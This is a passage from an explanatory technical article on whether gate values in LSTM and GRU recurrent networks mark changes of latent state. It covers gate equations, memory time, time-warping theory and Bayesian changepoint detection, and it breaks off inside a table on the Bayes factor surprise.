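# Do LSTM gates reveal state changes? Interpreting gating in recurrent networks

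## What is an LSTM gate, and what is a change point?

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one step at a time (a sensor reading every hour, say, or a slice of speech every few milliseconds) and carries a vector of numbers forward from each step to the next. That vector is all the network retains of what came before. In the simplest design, which Hirschi (2026), in *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning*, sets out, the network recomputes the whole vector at every step:

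$$h_t = \tanh(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$ and $h_{t-1}$ is the vector from the previous step. Training sets the weights $W_x$, $W_h$ and $b$, which are the same at every step. The function tanh maps each result into the range from −1 to 1.

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds gates. A gate is a value between 0 and 1 that the network learns to compute at each step and uses to multiply an internal signal. Some gates set how much of the old memory is kept, and others set how much new information is added. Gate values rise and fall over the sequence, and these movements may reflect events in the data. A forget gate that suddenly closes could indicate that the observed process has changed, depending on what the gate computes and what "changed" means.

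### Why the gates are there

*Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) introduced gates to solve a problem with training. A recurrent network learns by passing its error backwards through the steps, and each step back multiplies the error signal by some factor (a weight times the slope of the squashing function). After 100 steps, a factor of 0.9 leaves about 0.003% of the signal, while a factor of 1.1 makes it almost 14,000 times larger. The logistic sigmoid, a common squashing function at the time, has a slope of at most 0.25, so along any one path the signal shrinks whenever the weights are below 4 in absolute value. This shrinking is called the vanishing gradient problem, and in practice it prevents the network from learning, in any acceptable time, about causes far back in the sequence.

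Their remedy was a memory cell that feeds back into itself with a fixed weight of 1, so that the error inside it neither shrinks nor grows. Without gates, the same incoming weight has to let relevant inputs into the cell and keep irrelevant ones out, so training pushes it in conflicting directions. An input gate resolves this conflict by scaling what enters the cell, and an output gate likewise scales what leaves it. With these additions, the network could learn to connect events more than 1,000 steps apart.

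The 1997 LSTM cell had no forget gate. It added gated new content to its old content and could not scale the old content down. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000), in *Learning to Forget*, found that this design fails on continual streams, which are not divided into sequences with marked ends. Without resets, the cell's content may grow indefinitely until the network stops working. They added a gate through which a cell can "learn to reset itself at appropriate times". The new network easily solved continual versions of test problems, whereas the original LSTM had failed on those versions.

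This history is probably the best argument for reading a closing forget gate as a boundary marker, since the gate was added to reset the cell at ends that nobody had marked. But it only shows that a forget gate can learn to reset at boundaries. Training rewards low error on the task, and if other weights give equally low error, the forget gate need not close at the boundaries.

### The equations

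The LSTM in general use today, as Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, writes it (with slightly different symbols), is:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{forget gate}\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{input gate}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{output gate}\\
\tilde{c}_t &= \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c) && \text{candidate}\\
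c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t && \text{cell state}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{hidden state}
\end{aligned}
$$

The sigmoid $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ keeps every gate between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ means multiplication component by component. The cell state is the stored memory, the candidate is the proposed new content, and the hidden state is the part of the memory that the rest of the network receives. For example, suppose one component has an old cell value of 0.8 and a candidate of −0.5. With a forget gate of 0.9 and an input gate of 0.1, the new cell value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.67. With the two gate values swapped, it is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.37.

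Every component has its own gates, so a layer with 200 components has 200 forget gates, and "the forget gate" is shorthand for a vector or its average. As Hanada points out, a network can keep one component unchanged while it overwrites another. The gates are functions of the current input and the previous hidden state (and, in some versions, of the cell state), so they can move for reasons other than a change in the underlying process. The direct effect of the old cell state on the new one, $\partial c_t / \partial c_{t-1}$, is $f_t$. The forget gate replaces the fixed weight of 1 used in 1997, so a gate may stay near 1 because the task requires a long memory, whatever the process is doing.

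The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a leaner relative. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced it with a single vector $h_t$ in place of the cell and hidden states, and with two gates:

$$
\begin{aligned}
z_t &= \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1}) && \text{update gate}\\
r_t &= \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1}) && \text{reset gate}\\
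\tilde{h}_t &= \tanh(W x_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1})) && \text{candidate}\\
h_t &= (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde{h}_t + z_t \odot h_{t-1}
\end{aligned}
$$

The update gate sets the balance between old state and new content, so a single value replaces the LSTM's separate forget and input gates. Cho and colleagues expected different units to learn different timescales through it. The reset gate's name is a little misleading for anyone looking for change points, because the gate controls how much of the old state goes into the *candidate*. If $r_t$ is 0 and $z_t$ is 1, the old state passes through unchanged.

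Papers use two opposite conventions for the GRU's update gate. *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) writes the last line as $(1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$, which swaps the two weights used in the original GRU paper. *GRUCell* in the PyTorch library follows the original. An update gate of 0.9 therefore means "keep 90% of the old state" in some papers and "replace 90% of it" in others. From here on, a value near 1 means keep, and $1 - z$ converts any value from a paper with the opposite convention.

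### A machine that wears out

So much for the network. The other half of the question concerns the data, and a small example is enough to define the terms.

Suppose a machine is either healthy or worn, and an engineer can judge which only from hourly vibration readings. The readings scatter around 1.0 when the machine is healthy and around 1.5 when it is worn, with normally distributed noise (standard deviation 0.5) in both cases. Each hour, a healthy machine has a 1% chance of becoming worn, and a worn machine stays worn.

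This is a two-state hidden Markov model. An unobserved state moves from step to step with probabilities that depend only on its present value, and at each step it gives rise to an observation whose distribution depends on that state. With $s_t$ for the state and $y_t$ for the reading, a complete history has the probability

$$P(s_{1:T}, y_{1:T}) = P(s_1)\,P(y_1 \mid s_1)\prod_{t=2}^{T} P(s_t \mid s_{t-1})\,P(y_t \mid s_t)$$

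Engineers use such models for equipment that deteriorates abruptly, according to the review *Recent advances in data-driven methods for degradation modelling across applications* (2025). The review lists the choice of how many states to allow as one of the models' limitations.

The *latent state*, $s_t$, is the unobserved condition of the data-generating process that governs what the engineer observes. It can also be called a *stage*, a word that suits states with a fixed order, as with wear. A *change point* is a time at which the latent state switches, and with it the distribution of the data. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, define it as an abrupt variation in the generative parameters of a sequence. Because the definition concerns the distribution, one freak reading of 3.0 from a healthy machine is not a change point. A change point also need not shift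 the level of the data. When Adams and MacKay analysed daily stock-market returns from 1972 to 1975, they held the mean at zero and looked for changes in the variance.

The *hazard rate* is the probability that a change point occurs at a given step. For the healthy machine it is 0.01 in every hour, however long the machine has been running. In general it can depend on the time since the last change, and Adams and MacKay write it as

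$$H(\tau) = \frac{P(g = \tau)}{\sum_{t \ge \tau} P(g = t)}$$

where $g$ is the length of a stretch between change points. In words, this is the chance that a stretch ends at length $\tau$, given that it has lasted that long. A constant hazard implies that the lengths follow a geometric distribution, as *Bayesian Online Prediction of Change Points* (2019) also notes, and here the average healthy spell is 1/0.01 = 100 hours. If instead a healthy spell were equally likely to last any whole number of hours from 1 to 100, the hazard would be 1% in the first hour, 10% in the 91st and 100% in the last.

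Evidence for a change point builds up only after the change. A reading of 1.5 is what one would expect from a worn machine, but it is only about 1.6 times as likely to come from a worn machine as from a healthy one, so it takes a run of such readings to show that the machine has worn. No method that uses only the readings, with or without gates, can reliably identify the hour of the change as it happens.

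With real machines, somebody also has to decide where the stages begin. In *Hidden Markov Model-Based Remaining Useful Life Estimation of Rolling Bearings*, Ksoulos, Bourdalos and colleagues (2026) model a bearing as healthy, then degrading, then critical, and it never returns to an earlier stage. They trained the model on two bearings run to failure and tried it on a third. Nobody observed the stages directly. A bearing leaves the healthy stage when an indicator built from its vibration first exceeds the healthy average by three standard deviations, and a clustering step, which for a single indicator amounts to one more threshold, separates degrading from critical. These boundaries are sensible for scheduling maintenance, but they would be a weak test of gates, because a network fed the same vibration could match them just by responding to strong vibration.

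The number of stages is also a choice. *Heterogeneous Variational Inference for Markov Degradation Hazard Models* (2026) divides continuous health measurements of pumps into ordered states, each with its own baseline hazard. It explores using eight states, whereas earlier work on bridges, pavements and pipelines typically used three to five. Using more states can add change points to the same pump's history. Simulated data avoid both difficulties because the experimenter sets $s_t$ before generating the readings.

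### Reading a gate as a change detector

The common reading is that a sharp gate event, such as a fall in the forget gate or a rise in the input gate, marks a change of latent state. *Gate Activation Signal Analysis for Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Chung and Lee, 2017) applies this reading to speech, stating that when one phoneme (a basic unit of sound) gives way to the next, "the changes in signal characteristics are reflected in the gate activation signals". The idea is sensible because readings from before a machine wore out are a poor guide to its next reading, so a network that has to predict that reading would do well to discard them.

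The idea looks more obvious than it is because the word "state" has two meanings. The latent state is the condition of the machine behind the data. The machine became worn at some particular hour, whether or not anyone trained a network on its readings. The cell state is a vector of real numbers inside the model, and two LSTMs trained on the same readings from different starting weights will generally have different ones. "Hidden state" is more confusing still, since in a hidden Markov model it means the condition of the machine and in an LSTM it means $h_t$. Even "latent state" is ambiguous. *Liquid Latent State Dynamics for Interpretable Turbofan Degradation Modeling* (2026) uses it for the vector into which a network encodes engine data. One part of that vector is *intended* to represent the engine's health and another its operating conditions, but whether the health part tracks the engine's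 actual health needs to be tested.

To say that a network's gates "reveal" a change of latent state could mean any of three things.

*Alignment in time* is the claim that a signal inside the network changes when the latent state changes. Supporting it requires change times from a source other than the network, a definition, fixed in advance, of what counts as a gate event, and a count of false alarms as well as hits, since a gate that jumps at every step will never miss a change. It also requires comparing the gate with the raw input, because if the vibration reading jumps at the same moments, the gate may add no information.

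*Decodability* is the claim that the latent state can be read from the network's activity. The usual evidence is a probe, a simple model trained to identify the state as "healthy" or "worn" from the network's internal values. The probe has to succeed on sequences it was not trained on and do better than the same probe applied to the raw readings.

*Use* means that the network's output depends on that information. Even a strong correlation cannot establish this. It requires an intervention, in which researchers change the internal activity from its "healthy" pattern to its "worn" pattern, keep the readings the same, and check whether the prediction changes as it would for a worn machine.

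Even in the toy example, some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose an LSTM has one cell, with its forget gate fixed at 0.95 and its input gate fixed at 0.05. The candidate is about −0.5 for healthy readings and +0.5 for worn ones (ignoring noise), and the network predicts the next vibration reading from the cell. After the machine wears out, the cell drifts from −0.5 towards +0.5 and crosses zero on the 14th reading. From then on, its sign correctly gives the latent state. So the state is decodable and the network uses it to make predictions, even though neither gate has changed.

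Conversely, we could add a second cell whose forget gate drops for one step whenever the average reading shifts, and set every weight leading out of that cell to zero. Its gate would line up with the changes on a plot, but deleting the cell would not change any prediction.

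## What does a gate value say about how far the state moves?

Take a single LSTM cell with old value $c$, forget gate $f$, input gate $i$ and candidate $g$ (the $\tilde{c}_t$ of the full equations). Its new value is $fc + ig$. Subtracting the old value gives the distance the cell moves in one step:

$$\Delta c = i\,g - (1-f)\,c$$

The first term is the contribution of new content, and the second is the loss through forgetting. Only two of the four quantities are gates. The candidate and the old value can each be positive or negative, so the two terms may add up or cancel out. Here are four cases, all starting from $c = 1$:

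| Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | New content, $ig$ | Loss, $(1-f)c$ | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

(Strictly, a sigmoid only approaches 1, as does tanh, so some of these round numbers are limits.)

The first two cases have identical gates, but the cell state changes in only one of them. In the third, a plot of the gates would suggest a large change, because the forget gate drops sharply and the input gate opens. The cell discards 90% of its content, but its state stays the same because the new content equals what was discarded. The fourth case has the largest change in state, even though its forget gate is set to keep everything.

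Because the candidate lies between −1 and 1, the gate values limit the cell's movement in one step to at most $i + (1-f)|c|$. With $f = 0.99$, $i = 0.01$ and $c = 1$, that limit is 0.02. An input gate near 0 and a forget gate near 1 are therefore good evidence that the cell moved little in that step. The gates set no minimum, so values far from these show only that the cell could have moved a lot. Small steps also accumulate, which is how the cell that tracked the worn machine could change sign with both gates fixed.

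In a GRU, where one gate does both jobs, the identity is simpler:

$$\Delta h = (1-z)(\tilde{h} - h)$$

An update gate of 0.9 moves the state 10% of the way from its old value to the candidate. Calculating how far the state moves therefore also requires knowing the distance between the two.

An LSTM also has an output gate $o$ between the cell state $c$ and the rest of the network, which receives the hidden state $h = o \tanh(c)$. If the output gate jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 while $c$ stays at 1, the hidden state goes from about 0.08 to 0.69 although the stored memory has not changed. It is therefore better to plot $\Delta c$ and the change in $h$ next to the gates when looking for state changes. In a trained network, the gates and the candidate depend on the same inputs, so an open gate may usually come with a candidate that differs from the old value. That would be a property of the particular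 network, since the equations don't guarantee it.

### Leak and memory time

A sigmoid never quite reaches 0 or 1, so a cell with an ordinary forget gate loses a little of its content at every step. This loss, called leak, compounds. A forget gate held at 0.99 keeps $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, of the old content after 100 steps, while one held at 0.999 keeps 90%. The two gates would be indistinguishable on a plot with an axis from 0 to 1.

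If the forget gate stays constant, the content after $n$ steps is $f^n = e^{n \ln f}$ of what it was, which falls to $1/e$ (37%) after

$$T = -\frac{1}{\ln f} \approx \frac{1}{1-f}$$

steps. This is the cell's memory time. The approximation is good near 1 (99.5 steps against 100 for $f = 0.99$) and poor lower down (1.4 against 2 for $f = 0.5$). *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018) gives a worked case for a network whose only gate is a forget gate. A long-range cell with a gate of 0.9987, which has a memory time of about 770 steps, keeps at least 97% of its content over 20 steps.

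Long memory times are hard to reach with a sigmoid gate. A gate value of 0.99 requires a sigmoid input of 4.6, 0.999 requires 6.9 and 0.9999 requires 9.2. The sigmoid's slope, $f(1-f)$, shrinks about tenfold with each extra nine, which weakens the training signal where the gate needs fine adjustment. *Fast Saturating Gate for Learning Long Time Scales with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022) studies this problem in a minimal task, in which a cell must learn to retain a target fraction, close to 1, of its starting value. It concludes that gate functions that approach their limits faster than the sigmoid learn long time scales more efficiently. Other designs allow gates of exactly zero.

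As Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020) explain in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, the formula for $T$ assumes that no input arrives after the starting point and that no information leaks back into the cell through the hidden state. Real networks break these assumptions. If they held, the forget gate would depend only on its bias $b_f$, and $T$ would equal $1/\ln(1 + e^{-b_f})$. For running text, where input never stops, Mahto and colleagues put each unit's average forget gate value over a set of test sequences into the formula for $T$.

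They used this to compare two LSTM language models, one trained on ordinary English text and the other on artificial text in which each word depended only on the word before. The English model had a broad spread of memory times, with a tail of long ones. The other model's memory times fitted a narrow peak at half a step, equivalent to an average forget gate of 0.14. Its forget gates were low because older words didn't help predict the next one. The rule that generated the text never changed, so a forget gate that is always low is a poor sign of constant change in the data.

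Averaging also hides the events that a change-point search is meant to find. Suppose a forget gate stays at 0.99 for 99 steps and drops to 0.01 for one. The average is 0.98, which implies a memory time of 50 steps and 13.5% retention over the 100 steps. The actual retention is the product of the gate values, about 0.4%, because the single drop erased 99% of the stored value.

Ohno and Kumagai (2021), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Learning Long-term Temporal Dependencies*, object to interpreting the forget gate as a time scale under unrealistic assumptions. They argue that this interpretation is valid when the gradient of the loss with respect to the state shrinks exponentially going back in time.

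The simple formula can fail badly. For a cell with gates fixed at $f = i = 0.5$, an output gate near 1, and a candidate of $\tanh(10h)$, it gives a memory time of 1.4 steps. But if the cell starts at +1, the candidate is also almost exactly +1, so each step replaces half the cell's content with almost the same value. The cell stays near +1 indefinitely, and likewise near −1 if it starts there. This is a milder form of the third case in the table, in which the network keeps its state by rewriting it.

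### Gates as the speed of a clock

So far we have treated a gate value as the fraction of old content kept or new content added. Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can Recurrent Neural Networks Warp Time?*, found another interpretation by asking what a recurrent network needs to handle data that run faster or slower. Ungated networks handle such changes badly. Inserting a small, fixed number of blanks between the elements of a sequence can make a task impossible for them to learn, even though the sequence contains the same information.

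Their derivation starts from the ungated network. Write $F_t$ for its tanh term, so that $h_{t+1} = F_t$. This is what one gets by taking a step of length 1 in the continuous-time equation

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = F(t) - h(t)$$

in which the state is always heading for $F$. Now slow the data down by a constant factor $\alpha$. If a new character arrives only every ten steps, $\alpha = 0.1$. For the model to behave on the slowed data as it did on the original, its state has to move at a tenth of the speed, so the chain rule puts $\alpha$ in front of the whole right-hand side:

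$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \alpha\,[F(t) - h(t)]$$

Going back to steps of length 1 gives

$$h_{t+1} = \alpha F_t + (1-\alpha) h_t$$

This is a leaky network, which keeps a fixed share of its old state at every step. Its memory time is about $1/\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is learned, the network can adapt to any constant slowdown.

Real data speed up and slow down along the way, as when a speaker lingers over one word and rushes the next. Let $w(t)$ be the position in the original sequence at time $t$, where $w$ is any smooth function that only increases. The same chain-rule argument replaces the constant $\alpha$ by the derivative $w'(t)$, the local speed of time. The network does not receive $w'(t)$, so it has to estimate it from the data seen up to that point. Calling the estimate $\alpha_t$,

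$$h_{t+1} = \alpha_t F_t + (1-\alpha_t) h_t$$

This is a gated network with an input gate of $\alpha_t$ and a forget gate of $1 - \alpha_t$. A sigmoid suits $\alpha_t$ because its output lies between 0 and 1. Time never runs backwards, so $\alpha_t$ must be positive, and the step from continuous to discrete time is a fair approximation only while $\alpha_t$ is at most about 1. Giving each unit its own $\alpha_t$ lets units operate on different time scales and brings the equation close to that of a GRU or an LSTM cell.

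Rearranging the last equation gives $\Delta h = \alpha_t(F_t - h_t)$, which is the speed times the remaining distance. This has the same form as the GRU identity, with the gate now interpreted as the speed.

The result applies only to data that has been stretched in time, and a discrete network cannot track events that happen faster than its time steps. The invariance also depends on how accurately the network has learned to estimate speed. An LSTM has separate forget and input gates, and training does not force them to add up to 1.

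To test the idea, Tallec and Ollivier gave networks of 64 units the task of outputting the previous character of a random sequence, which is trivial without warping. They then repeated each character a fixed or random number of times. Leaky networks solved the fixed version perfectly but not the random one, while gated networks solved both. One way to solve the random version is to open the gate when a new character arrives and hold it nearly shut during the repeats. Such a gate would mark the boundaries between characters perfectly. It is unknown whether the trained gates did this, because Tallec and Ollivier compared losses, not gate values. Neighbouring characters also always differed before repetition, so such a gate would only mark changes already visible in the raw input.

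The derivation also led to a recipe for starting values. If the relevant dependencies span about $T$ steps, the forget gate should start near $1 - 1/T$ and the input gate near $1/T$. Inverting the sigmoid gives biases of

$$b_f = \ln(T-1), \qquad b_i = -b_f$$

with a different $T$ for each unit, drawn at random up to the longest span expected. For $T = 100$ the forget bias is 4.6. The conventional starting bias of 1 gives a gate of 0.73 and a memory time of under four steps. On a synthetic task of adding two marked numbers in a sequence of 750, the new recipe made training converge seven times faster. On predicting the next character of Wikipedia text, where short-range dependencies probably dominate, it made almost no difference.

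So a forget gate may sit near 0.99 because a programmer set it there before training. Tallec and Ollivier recommended these values only as a starting point, partly because an abrupt change of time scale can be useful when rare events occur. The change-detector reading is therefore still possible, but testing it requires looking at how a gate moves around its usual level.

High gate values can also help training. *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (Livi, 2026) analyses how far back a network can detect a dependency from a limited number of training sequences. The gates and the training algorithm together determine how quickly the learning signal fades with distance. If it fades exponentially, the detectable span grows only with the logarithm of the number of sequences. Slower fading extends the span more effectively than extra data does. This is another reason gates might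 stay near "keep" while the observed process changes.

### Slow modes and switch-like gates

A network of hundreds of units holds memory in patterns of activity as well as in individual cells. These patterns can be studied with the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a small disturbance of the state at one step affects the state at the next. Its eigenvalues give the factors by which disturbances in particular directions grow or shrink. A disturbance in a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.99 shrinks by 1% per step, so that direction has a memory time of about 100 steps. Directions in which disturbances decay this slowly are called slow modes.

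Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020), in *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*, worked out these eigenvalues for large networks with random weights. As they made the GRU's update gates or the LSTM's forget gates more switch-like (more sensitive, so that most values lie near 0 or 1), more eigenvalues gathered near 1. In the limit where a GRU's update gates are perfect switches with no bias, half of them are at "keep" at any moment, and a corresponding half of the eigenvalues equal 1. The LSTM's input and output gates mainly affect the size of the largest eigenvalue, and hence whether disturbances die out or grow.

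The same paper points out that the GRU's update gate does not affect the network's fixed points, the states where it can rest under constant input. At a fixed point $h = zh + (1-z)\tilde{h}$, and for any $z$ below 1 this reduces to $h = \tilde{h}$. The location of a fixed point therefore depends on the candidate $\tilde{h}$, and through it on the reset gate. The update gate determines how fast the network approaches or leaves that point.

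This does not carry over to a standard LSTM. Setting $\Delta c = 0$ in the cell identity gives a resting value of

$$c^* = \frac{i\,g}{1-f}$$

when the gates and the candidate are constant. If $i = 1-f$, the gates cancel and the cell rests at $g$, as in a GRU. Otherwise they matter. With $g = 0.5$ and $f = 0.9$, an input gate of 0.1 leads to a resting value of 0.5, and an input gate of 0.2 leads to 1. An LSTM's gates can therefore change its destination as well as its speed.

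*Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks* (Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab, 2021) took the theory further in a continuous-time model. (Here, an update gate near 1 means keep the state, the reverse of the paper's notation.) Over a wide range of weights, sufficiently switch-like update gates slow an otherwise unstable network until disturbances in many directions neither grow nor fade for a long time. The network then has something close to a line attractor, a continuous line of resting states. An input can push the network along this line, and the network stays where it is when the input ends. In one simulation, an input lasting 10 time units left a lasting trace if it pointed along a slow direction; otherwise the trace quickly disappeared. Unlike earlier models of this kind of memory, the gated network did not need finely tuned weights.

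External input enters this model outside the gate, so the state can move along the line while the update gates stay at "keep", much as in the fourth case of the table. This is a problem for detecting change points from gates, because a network could record a new latent state as a new position on the line with little change in its update gates.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also describe two ways to erase a memory. Shutting the output gate cuts off the recurrent input that sustains the state, which then decays to zero. A pulse of input to the update gates can instead make the network temporarily chaotic, which scrambles the stored memory. A researcher who watched only the update gates could miss the first kind of erasure. These results are for random, untrained networks, and training changes the weights, but they suggest a control for any claim about gates. If an untrained network run on the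 same data has gate jumps at the same places, the jumps are not evidence that training taught the network to detect changes.

### Rescaling a trained LSTM

If gates set the speed of a network, it should be possible to take a trained one and change its speed by adjusting the gates alone. Hirschi tried this in 2026 with a model of moisture in dead wood, which matters for predicting wildfires. A twig and a log respond to the weather in roughly the same way, but the log is much slower. Foresters classify dead wood by the time it needs to complete 63% of its response to a change in conditions: 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 hours. In the simplest model, moisture $m$ moves towards an equilibrium $E$ set by the weather:

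$$m_{t+1} = a\,m_t + (1-a)\,E_{t+1}, \qquad a = e^{-1/T}$$

The weight $a$ on the past is about 0.37 for 1-hour wood, 0.905 for 10-hour wood, 0.99 for 100-hour wood and 0.999 for 1,000-hour wood.

A one-unit LSTM can reproduce this process if its forget gate is $a$, its input gate is $1-a$, its output gate is almost 1 and the identity function replaces both uses of tanh. Replacing $a$ with $a^\gamma$ makes the process $\gamma$ times faster and requires changing only the biases of the forget and input gates. Hirschi proved that the error can be made as small as desired, and checked the method on an object cooling from 50 to 20 degrees. Lowering the cooling constant from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the forget gate from 0.61 to 0.95 and lowers the input gate from 0.39 to 0.05. Across ten cooling speeds, all approaching the same 20 degrees, the LSTM stayed within about 0.002 degrees of the true curve.

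A network trained on real data is more complicated. Hirschi's had 64 LSTM units and 21,825 parameters, and had learned from more than 65 million hourly sensor readings of 10-hour wood. To adapt it to the other classes, Hirschi shifted all 64 forget biases by one number and all 64 input biases by another, choosing the pair that best fitted field measurements from Oklahoma. The table gives averages over 100 separately trained copies of the network, with the standard deviation of the shifts. Errors are root-mean-square, in percentage points of moisture, measured on later data from the same site. The "no transfer" column is a baseline that uses nothing learned from 10-hour wood.

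| Wood | Shift in forget bias | Shift in input bias | Error, no transfer | Error, two shifts | Error, all weights retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-hour (moisture up to 30%) | −1.31 ± 0.50 | +1.82 ± 2.19 | 3.60 | 3.35 | 3.59 |
| 100-hour | +1.89 ± 0.61 | −1.01 ± 2.06 | 2.60 | 2.38 | 1.75 |
| 1,000-hour | +1.15 ± 1.46 | −1.62 ± 3.81 | 2.16 | 2.22 | 2.13 |

The forget gate matched the theory for two of the three classes. All 100 copies needed a lower forget bias for the faster 1-hour wood and a higher one for the 100-hour wood. The speed of the predictions also changed. They followed the daily weather for 1-hour wood and varied slowly for the larger classes.

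However, the gains in accuracy over the baseline are modest, and there is no gain for 1,000-hour wood. On a test that includes very wet 1-hour wood, the shifted network does much worse than the baseline (10.3 against 6.3). Hirschi attributes this largely to sensors in the original data that never read above about 28%, a problem that predates the shifts and that they do not fix. The input shifts vary so widely that some copies needed a change opposite to the predicted direction.

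It is also hard to recover the physical time scale from the fitted gates. The forget bias averaged 1.14 before adaptation. If that average were the whole input to the sigmoid, the memory time would be about 3.6 hours for the 10-hour model. The shifts from adaptation would change it to 1.3 hours for the 1-hour class, 21 hours for the 100-hour class and 10 hours for the 1,000-hour class, so the slowest wood would have a shorter gate memory than the 100-hour wood. This is a rough calculation, since real gates also respond to the weather and the hidden state.

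The intervention probably changed the cells' resting value as well as how fast they reach it. Hirschi fitted the two shifts separately, so they need not preserve the ratio $i/(1-f)$. On the same rough calculation, this ratio rises from 2.2 in the 10-hour model to 6.3 in the 100-hour one.

### A change of speed without a change of state, and the reverse

The cooling example separates the two kinds of change. If someone turns on a fan, the object cools faster, so an LSTM that follows its temperature needs a lower forget gate and a higher input gate, although the object will still end up at the room's temperature of 20 degrees. If someone instead moves the object into a room at 5 degrees with the same air flow, the cooling constant stays the same, and so do the correct gates. The candidate, which carries the room temperature, drops from 20 to 5, and the cell falls toward it.

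The same thing can happen in the vibration-monitoring example. Suppose a network averages the readings over roughly the last ten hours, and the engineer switches the data logger from one reading an hour to one every ten minutes. Ten hours now spans 60 steps instead of 10, so the forget gate should rise from 0.9 to about 0.983, even though the machine's health hasn't changed. If the machine later wears out, the readings shift from around 1.0 to around 1.5 but keep arriving at the same rate, so the time-warping argument does not predict a change in the gate.

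Whether the gates reveal a state change depends largely on what the analyst calls the state. If the latent state is whether the fan is on, then the change of speed is itself the change of state, and the gates are the right place to look for it. The same is true of any process whose stages differ mainly in how quickly they unfold. If the stages differ in level, as with the worn machine, a gate can mark the change only if it moves for some other reason. The most plausible reason is still that old readings now predict new ones poorly.

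## Could a gate compute the probability that a change has occurred?

If we know how often changes happen and how the data behave between them, we can use probability theory to calculate exactly how much to discount old readings when a change may have happened. Part of this calculation has the same mathematical form as a gate, so a gate could in principle act as a change detector.

### The time since the last change

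Adams and MacKay's method infers the *run length*, the number of steps since the last change point. If we knew the current run had lasted 12 steps, we would predict the next observation from the last 12 and ignore everything earlier. We don't know the run length, so the algorithm keeps a probability for every possible value and averages the corresponding predictions, weighted by those probabilities.

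From one step to the next, a run either grows by one or drops to zero. With a constant hazard rate $H$, these events have probabilities $1-H$ and $H$. Write $\pi_t^{(r)}$ for the probability of the new observation $y_t$, given only the data in a run of length $r$. The update has a growth term and a reset term:

$$
\begin{aligned}
P(r_t = r+1,\, y_{1:t}) &= P(r_{t-1} = r,\, y_{1:t-1})\;\pi_t^{(r)}\,(1-H)\\
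P(r_t = 0,\, y_{1:t}) &= \sum_r P(r_{t-1} = r,\, y_{1:t-1})\;\pi_t^{(r)}\,H
\end{aligned}
$$

Dividing each result by the total gives the new probabilities. For example, suppose the run length is 10 with probability 0.6 or 2 with probability 0.4, and the hazard rate is 0.05. The new observation has probability 0.1 if the run length is 10 and 0.3 if it is 2. The growth terms are 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.057 and 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.114, and the reset term is (0.06 + 0.12) × 0.05 = 0.009. Dividing by the total of 0.18 gives a probability of 0.32 that the run length is now 11, 0.63 that it is 3 and 0.05 that it is 0. The observation has made it more likely that a change happened a few steps ago.

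The probability of a reset came out equal to the hazard rate, as it always does when the hazard is constant. *Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks* (2026) points out that both terms contain the same predictive probabilities, which cancel. A reset at step $t$ means that the *next* observation starts the new run, so $y_t$ is no evidence for or against it. A change first shows up one step later, at run length 1. A plot of the probability of run length 0 is therefore a flat line, so it isn't useful for comparing gates with this algorithm.

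Adams and MacKay tried the method on 4,050 magnetic measurements taken while drilling a well, assuming an average of 250 measurements between changes. The inferred run length dropped where the mean jumped, and the predictions became less certain just afterwards because few measurements had been taken since the jump. The list of possible run lengths grows with every observation, but the algorithm can discard very improbable ones.

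### Continuing or starting again

A single gate could not hold a whole distribution over run lengths. But Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise*, showed that each step of the same inference comes down to mixing two beliefs. Let $\theta$ be the quantity to learn, such as the current average reading, and suppose that at a change it takes a new value unrelated to the old one. One belief continues from everything learned so far and adds the new observation. The other starts again from the prior (the belief held before any data) and adds only the new observation. The exact new belief is

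$$\pi_{\text{new}}(\theta) = (1-\gamma)\,\pi_{\text{continue}}(\theta) + \gamma\,\pi_{\text{restart}}(\theta)$$

The weight $\gamma$ is the probability that a change came just before the newest observation. It depends on the *Bayes factor surprise*,

$$S = \frac{P(y \mid \text{prior})}{P(y \mid \text{current belief})}$$

and on the prior odds of a change, $m = H/(1-H)$:

$$\gamma = \frac{mS}{1+mS}$$

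This is Bayes' rule in terms of odds. The odds of a change are $m$ before the observation, and the observation multiplies them by $S$. Odds of $mS$ correspond to a probability of $mS/(1+mS)$.

| Surprise $S$ | $\gamma$ at hazard rate 0.05 | $\gamma$ at hazard rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
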